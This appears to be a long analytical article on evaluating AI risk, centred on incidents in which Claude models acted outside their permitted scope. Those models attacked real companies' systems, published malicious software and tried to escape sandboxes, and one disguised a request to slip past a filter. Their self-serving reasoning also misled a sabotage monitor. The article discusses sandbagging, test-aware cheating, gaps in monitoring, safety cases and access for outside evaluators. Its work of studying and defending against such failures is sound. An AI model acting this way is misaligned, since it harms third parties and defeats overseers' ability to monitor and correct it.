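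The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the result as a sign of a real system for only 1% of its actions. It described the result as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address whether it was real for 27%. Part of this gap could be reasonable, since the original model's prompt described a simulation and the copies presumably had no such prompt. But the prompt also said there was no internet access, and the model had plenty of evidence that this was wrong.

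The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the malicious software, about 88% of its answers said they might. By the time it published the software, almost none did, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When it did say there was some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted that answer in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

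These answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

The first account fitted Opus 4.7 even less well, because that model wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system, but when asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

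Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled an automated monitor as well. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor it uses to look for sabotage and recklessness, which flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Rerunning the transcripts from the middle

Resampling gave the clearest evidence about what had driven the models. For continuations of several turns, another Claude model invented the tools' replies.

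In the original transcript, the research model attacked outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have taken this fairly reassuring but rare outcome for the model's normal response.

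The model might still have stopped later. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the total chance of stopping would reach 50% after about 120 actions. But if a model has just produced a reason to continue, the same reason may well lead it to continue again, possibly indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, it stopped in every continuation. It stopped in 14% of continuations after a neutral opening and in none after a statement that the setting was simulated. The researchers also told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that the attack depended heavily on the model having no acceptable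 way to give up.

For Mythos 5, the researchers added evidence, such as genuine security certificates, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. A black-box tester who asked the model whether it understood the situation would have seen a large improvement, even though its actions hardly changed.

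Only an unambiguous statement consistently stopped the model from continuing with its original plan. When the tool's output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with that plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work came after it.

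Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in 69% of unedited continuations, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. This makes sense because the model already thought the company was real but assumed it had permission.

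The AI Security Institute ran similar experiments on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past the real maintainer of a software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task. After about four edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person, the model said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every continuation. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 continuations, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

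This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement was enough. The position of the text may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while the Institute put its warnings in a long summary, after which the model worked for up to 50 turns.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. The model may simply continue the pattern of its earlier harmful actions in the transcript, and invented tool replies can't fully reproduce a real network. Comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than the rates themselves, because both versions share most of these faults.

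### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to search Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model hadn't written down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

The researchers used the lens to look for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that described the environment as simulated. The lens registered these words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the sentences themselves contained no hedging. At 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

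The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would give the same signal in a network that really was simulated. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated payment page while the autoencoder described a "real" one that had just loaded. That could reflect unstated doubt that the page was simulated, or it could mean only that the page worked. Running the autoencoder on transcripts from a sealed test network would help distinguish these explanations.

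The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could have a harmless explanation, since the model was in fact writing an argument that the environment was simulated.

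For the research model, the team found the same signal in ten of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is a sensible control, but its value depends on how many answers it covered. If it covered only the other 15 answers to the same question, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal in any of them, even if the signal were equally common in both groups. In the model's original reasoning, the autoencoder gave a consistent sign of rationalisation at only one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real.

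Anthropic calls the interpretability results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. Autoencoders can produce false details, the lens scores single words, and both are sensitive to how researchers set them up. The company still puts the most trust in the chain of thought and in the model's answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising after the mistake in July, but this time the company could check the model's statements against its behaviour in hundreds of reruns. The case for biased reasoning would be almost as strong without the interpretability results, which agree with those checks.

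### Replications with newer models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. In the main simulation, a model worked on a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside its scope. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. They also built coding and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The AI Security Institute independently wrote 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

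| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's impossible task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attempted delivery in the Institute's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 in every column, but much of this apparent progress comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model. In Anthropic's impossible task, they do no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which caused severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs.

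The figures of roughly 80% and 30% come from tests in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often these models cause harm in use. Nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. The rates also depend on the scenario. Anthropic built another simulation, based on an incident in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's production models carried out that attack, including Mythos 5, the worst model in the table, so an assessor who used only this scenario would have found nothing wrong with it.

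Replaying the original transcripts gave similarly uneven results. Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost never held back at the point where the research model had started attacking its neighbours.

Results from a simulated replication are also hard to interpret because models that call it a simulation are right. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they described the environment as simulated. The models might be more careful on a real network, in which case the replication overstates the danger, but Mythos 5 made similar claims on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model describes its environment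 as a simulation.

The newer models' low rates could also make them look safer than they are. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the Institute's runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but that result can also mislead, because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

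### Outside reviews

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary on the July disclosure for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the incidents were mostly failures of containment and that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated network would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation protects outsiders only during a test. Many customers deliberately connect agents to the internet, so assessors still need to know what the model does online.

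The AI Security Institute's study is the most detailed outside evidence so far, although it concerns a separate incident and its researchers shared findings with Anthropic while they worked. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. In October, METR researchers published a critique of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

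## Deciding what the evidence allows an assessor to claim

Someone eventually has to turn the test results, reruns and interpretability readings into a decision about release. A common way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the nerve agent example, it might contain the following:

- Claim: the released product will give a member of the public a workable recipe in fewer than one in a million requests for one.
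- Argument: the model refuses almost all such requests, a separate filter blocks most of the answers that get through, and the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying.
- Evidence: tests of the model and filter together, attacks by hired experts, and records of how quickly the company closes accounts.
- Assumptions: the test requests resemble real ones, the grader can recognise a workable recipe, and the filter is on for everyone.

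Assumptions are easy to overlook because people often don't test them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even perfectly accurate tests of those filters would have had no bearing on these exchanges. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

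A safety case can support one use of a model and not another. Anthropic intends to use a model known only as Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's disclosures, Anthropic first tried the model in places with better controls, after a short review. The evidence for such early reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, versions of the model saved earlier in training, so reviewers have to assume that later training changed nothing important.

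### How much evidence each claim needs

Small differences in the wording of a claim can greatly change the evidence it needs. The table lists some common claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Whether the evidence exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| We observed no failure | The configuration, the complete outputs, a definition of failure and a reliable grader | Yes |
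| The failure rate is below x on requests like these | Enough independent runs on prompts from a stated population | Yes for moderate values of x, rarely for very small ones |
| The failure rate will stay below x in use | The same, plus reasons to think that real requests and settings match the test and that the model behaves the same in both | Partly, for common behaviour in ordinary use |
| The model can't do this dangerous task | Tests without refusals that are hard enough to find the model's limit | Sometimes, but less often as models improve |
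| This is why the model did it | Changes to the suspected cause that alter the behaviour, on new inputs as well | For some individual behaviours |
| The model has no hidden aim | A search that is known to find most naturally occurring aims, or a full account of the model's computation | No |

If 3,000 independent requests for a nerve agent recipe produce no harmful answer, the assessor can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.1% in the configuration tested. To say that the model "is safe against nerve agent requests", the assessor would also need evidence about attackers, other languages and later versions of the product.

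Claims that a model lacks an ability are becoming harder to support. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy for that, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and limited information from Anthropic, so the conclusion is a reasonable judgement rather than a measured limit.

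For the last row, an assessor can make a more modest claim about the search itself. An assessor who used a natural language autoencoder could truthfully write, "We searched for a hidden objective and found nothing, using a method that finds about 15% of planted objectives of a particular kind," though this should not reassure readers much.

### Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public attempts to argue for the claim in the last row, or one close to it. It covers the models that existed on July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2. The section on misalignment is about whether a model with broad access inside an organisation could cause a catastrophe, and it covers eight ways this might happen, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of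 the company's control.

Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. Anthropic adds that understanding it this well may require interpretability tools that don't yet exist. The definition therefore covers computations that nobody can currently observe. This is sensible, but it makes it very hard to show that a model has no misaligned computations.

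The argument divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that occurs across a wide range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that occurs only in narrow conditions ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

risk = P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm left unprevented

Known misalignment certainly exists, because Anthropic has seen its models break rules to finish difficult tasks. The company argues that the expected harm from it is low. For severe pervasive misalignment, the argument depends mainly on the first factor, and Anthropic judges its existence "very unlikely" for four reasons:

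- It trained earlier models in similar ways and found no such misalignment in them.
- It has deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and the resulting misbehaviour was easy to notice.
- It thinks its training is unlikely to have produced a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.
- Its alignment tests before release found no sign of severe misalignment.

Each reason alone supports a weaker claim than the conclusion. Anthropic calls pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the first or last reason, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on either of the other two. Several weak reasons can together justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of severe misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each finding is three times as likely with a sound model as with a severely misaligned one.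 Four independent findings would change the odds to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If the findings depend so heavily on a shared assumption that they count as only one, the odds become 1 to 12, or about 8%.

The conclusion also follows partly from the definitions. Misalignment counts as pervasive only if it is so widespread that training or testing would be expected to reveal it, so if nobody has seen it, it is almost bound to be unlikely. Most of the difficulty then lies in assessing context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues, with less confidence, that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, partly because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true but finds the arguments weak, and points out that the "context" could be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested.

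### Whether the signs would have been visible

Finding no sign of something is evidence of its absence only if signs would probably have appeared if it were present. Anthropic therefore begins by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat its oversight methods. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had instead begun with prior expectations based on earlier models and training incentives.

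In tests, the models perform badly when a task requires them to reason without writing the steps down, keep things out of the chain of thought, disguise their actions or misbehave only at well-chosen moments. But a model that was good at hiding things might do badly on these tests to hide that ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of its other claims would fail if they did.

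The argument isn't completely circular, because earlier models were presumably too weak to fake incompetence, so a model that started doing so might fall suspiciously far below the trend. This reasoning is weaker if abilities can jump between generations, a possibility Anthropic lists as another limitation. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now.

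An Anthropic experiment shows how a clean test result can mislead. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means. According to Mowshowitz, the model then cheated on impossible programming tasks more often than before, but significantly less when the prompt described the task as a test for cheating. That description hardly changed the behaviour of the version without this training. The trained model still looked fairly well aligned when the context contained nothing like a grader. An assessor who ran only ordinary conversations or tests labelled as tests for cheating could have missed much of the problem.

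Anthropic also relies on monitoring its models' work inside the company. It expects that a model trying to cause serious harm would need several attempts, that many would take place where monitors look, and that staff would discover at least one in time. If monitors read a share c of the relevant actions and recognise a share d of the harmful ones they read, then over k independent attempts

P(at least one detected) = 1 − (1 − c × d)^k

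With c at 25%, d at 50% and ten attempts, the probability is 74%. One of Anthropic's monitors covers about a quarter of one class of potentially impactful actions, although others cover different traffic more fully. The 50% is only an illustration. In Anthropic's own evaluations, a second stage of filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying transcripts a week.

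The formula fails if attempts are not independent. A model that acted only in unmonitored places would never be caught, however often it tried. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. A METR employee who probed the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic overlooked its models' attacks on real systems until it ran a large retrospective search. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the first that no such cases remain, because it found all four known incidents again. But it looked for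 signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of hidden misbehaviour.

### The part played by interpretability

Interpretability has a supporting role in this argument. The evidence on covert capabilities comes from tests, so it matters whether the models recognise them. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by what natural language autoencoders indicate about this, but Anthropic warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

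In another case, an autoencoder's output contradicted a model's account of what it was doing. Anthropic had asked an agent running Mythos 5 to collect data from a public web page but had forbidden it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent described the second in its reasoning as a harmless test of the connection. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, the autoencoder's output suggested that the agent was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction. The agent had also disguised the request to keep the filter from recognising it, so a careful reader of its actions would probably have reached the same conclusion.

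This is a good use of the method, because an alarming description gave investigators something to check. But the safety case requires evidence that the autoencoder would have produced alarming descriptions if the model had been severely misaligned. Nobody has shown this for naturally arising misalignment, and the low success rates in auditing games suggest that it isn't true yet.

Training may also have weakened some of the other evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading during training "quite a lot". A model graded this way may learn to write reasoning that graders like, but monitors rely on that reasoning to see what the model is doing. Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic included in the document, also raised the possibility that training had taught the models to do well on the alignment tests.

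### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot version of this kind of argument for Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was very low but not completely negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the overall rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

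That may sound inconsistent, but there is a good reason to give a higher rating than an argument implies. The argument itself may be wrong:

risk = (1 − e) × r1 + e × r2

Here e is the probability that the argument has a serious flaw, r1 is the risk if it is sound, and r2 is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the argument is sound and one in 100 if it is flawed, and there is a 5% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then about six in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The incidents gave Anthropic reason to raise e even if it couldn't identify which step had failed.

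Mowshowitz would call the risk at least "low" and leans towards "medium". He also argues that the overall risk can't be "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. This seems right if the ratings stand for fixed ranges of probability. But Anthropic doesn't appear to define them strictly, and without definitions it is hard to show that any rating is wrong.

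*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) treats this as a general problem. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. A formal safety case would still be useful. Anthropic's numbered claims, for example, let critics say which ones they reject. But a reader estimating how often the monitors miss something needs the test results more than the rating.

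### Whether a safe release requires an explanation

Few researchers think that interpretability alone could support a safety case. In its 2025 paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind judged the field very far from the confidence such a case would need. Natural language autoencoders, introduced since then, are a real advance, but the evidence on confabulation and missed objectives suggests that this judgement still holds.

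The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda therefore sees interpretability as one layer among several. A tool that misses most hidden objectives can still be worth using if it sometimes finds one that behavioural tests miss. How much it adds depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. A model that recognises a test may change its answers without a matching change in its activations, so a probe might catch what a black-box test misses. If the developer has trained the model against both the probe and the test, the two may well fail together.

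Others question whether an explanation is necessary. Writing about medical AI in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that careful testing of outcomes can justify using a system that nobody can explain. Doctors used aspirin for decades because it worked, without knowing how, while many treatments with plausible mechanisms turned out to be useless or harmful. A convincing description of a feature can mislead an assessor in the same way.

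London's argument is strong for a system that reads scans. The task is narrow, doctors can eventually find out whether the reading was correct, and the hospital can test the system on patients like its own. A general-purpose agent is a harder case. People use it for tasks that no trial included, attackers look for inputs that make it fail, and the developer may replace it within months. Unlike a drug, it may also recognise when it is being tested. If it has a hidden aim that it would act on only under rare conditions, assessors may have no outcome to measure until it is too late.

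Defenders of outcome testing can reply that drugs are also monitored after approval, and that experience in use already plays a part in AI safety cases. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was reasonable for the review, but nobody can have it before a first release. A company can get some of it by starting with a small group of users, as long as it would notice the incidents it is looking for.

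Whether an assessor needs an explanation of a model's behavior depends on the claim. Good sampling and monitoring can be enough to support a claim about the failure rate in ordinary use. They can't show that a model has no hidden aim, because outcomes alone can't rule out an aim that the model would act on only later. The available explanations can't rule it out either. The assessor therefore has to rely on limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions, or state plainly that the question remains open.

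### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Apollo Research highlights several of the Code's requirements that affect the quality of evidence. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour in several risk areas, including loss of control. They must prompt and configure the model to reduce the chance that it deceives testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin for the limits and uncertainties of the assessment.

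The last requirement resembles Anthropic's decision to report "low" when its arguments seemed to support "very low". The Code says that a company's own evaluators need adequate access, which can include the chain of thought, activations, gradients and token scores, but it doesn't require an explanation of the model's inner workings. Apollo wants European guidelines to define state-of-the-art access for outsiders.

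California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to give those evaluators any particular access. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer therefore has a legal as well as a scientific reason not to write "the model has no hidden aim" when it means "we found none".

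### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for loss-of-control risks, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. It wants them to have at least the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune the model, and its activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

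| Access | What it adds for an outside evaluator |
|---|---|
| The product on sale | Behaviour with all safeguards on |
| Token probabilities | Estimates of rare answers from fewer runs |
| Raw chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | Stated suspicions of a test, and abilities that refusals would hide |
| Editing the chain of thought, and fine-tuning | Experiments on whether a suspicion changes behaviour, and stronger attempts to bring out an ability |
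| Activations and steering | Probes, autoencoders and suppression of evaluation awareness |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | Checks on whether the developer tested what it says it tested |

Apollo also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That goes further than the evidence, since tests built from real conversations have predicted many kinds of common misbehaviour fairly well. Apollo's business is running such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome as well as expertise. But most of its list is sensible. The middle rows of the table are probably the most valuable now, because editing and rerunning transcripts has given clearer answers than reading activations. Activations are still worth sharing, if only so that outsiders can check the interpretability results that developers now cite in their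 safety cases.

Developers worry about trade secrets and stolen weights. Apollo proposes doing sensitive evaluations in isolated environments, though it acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the details. Developers can also bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

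According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

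These terms are much better than those for METR's first review of the August document, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes their review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk is reached when automation doubles the pace of progress, and the company thought its models were still below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
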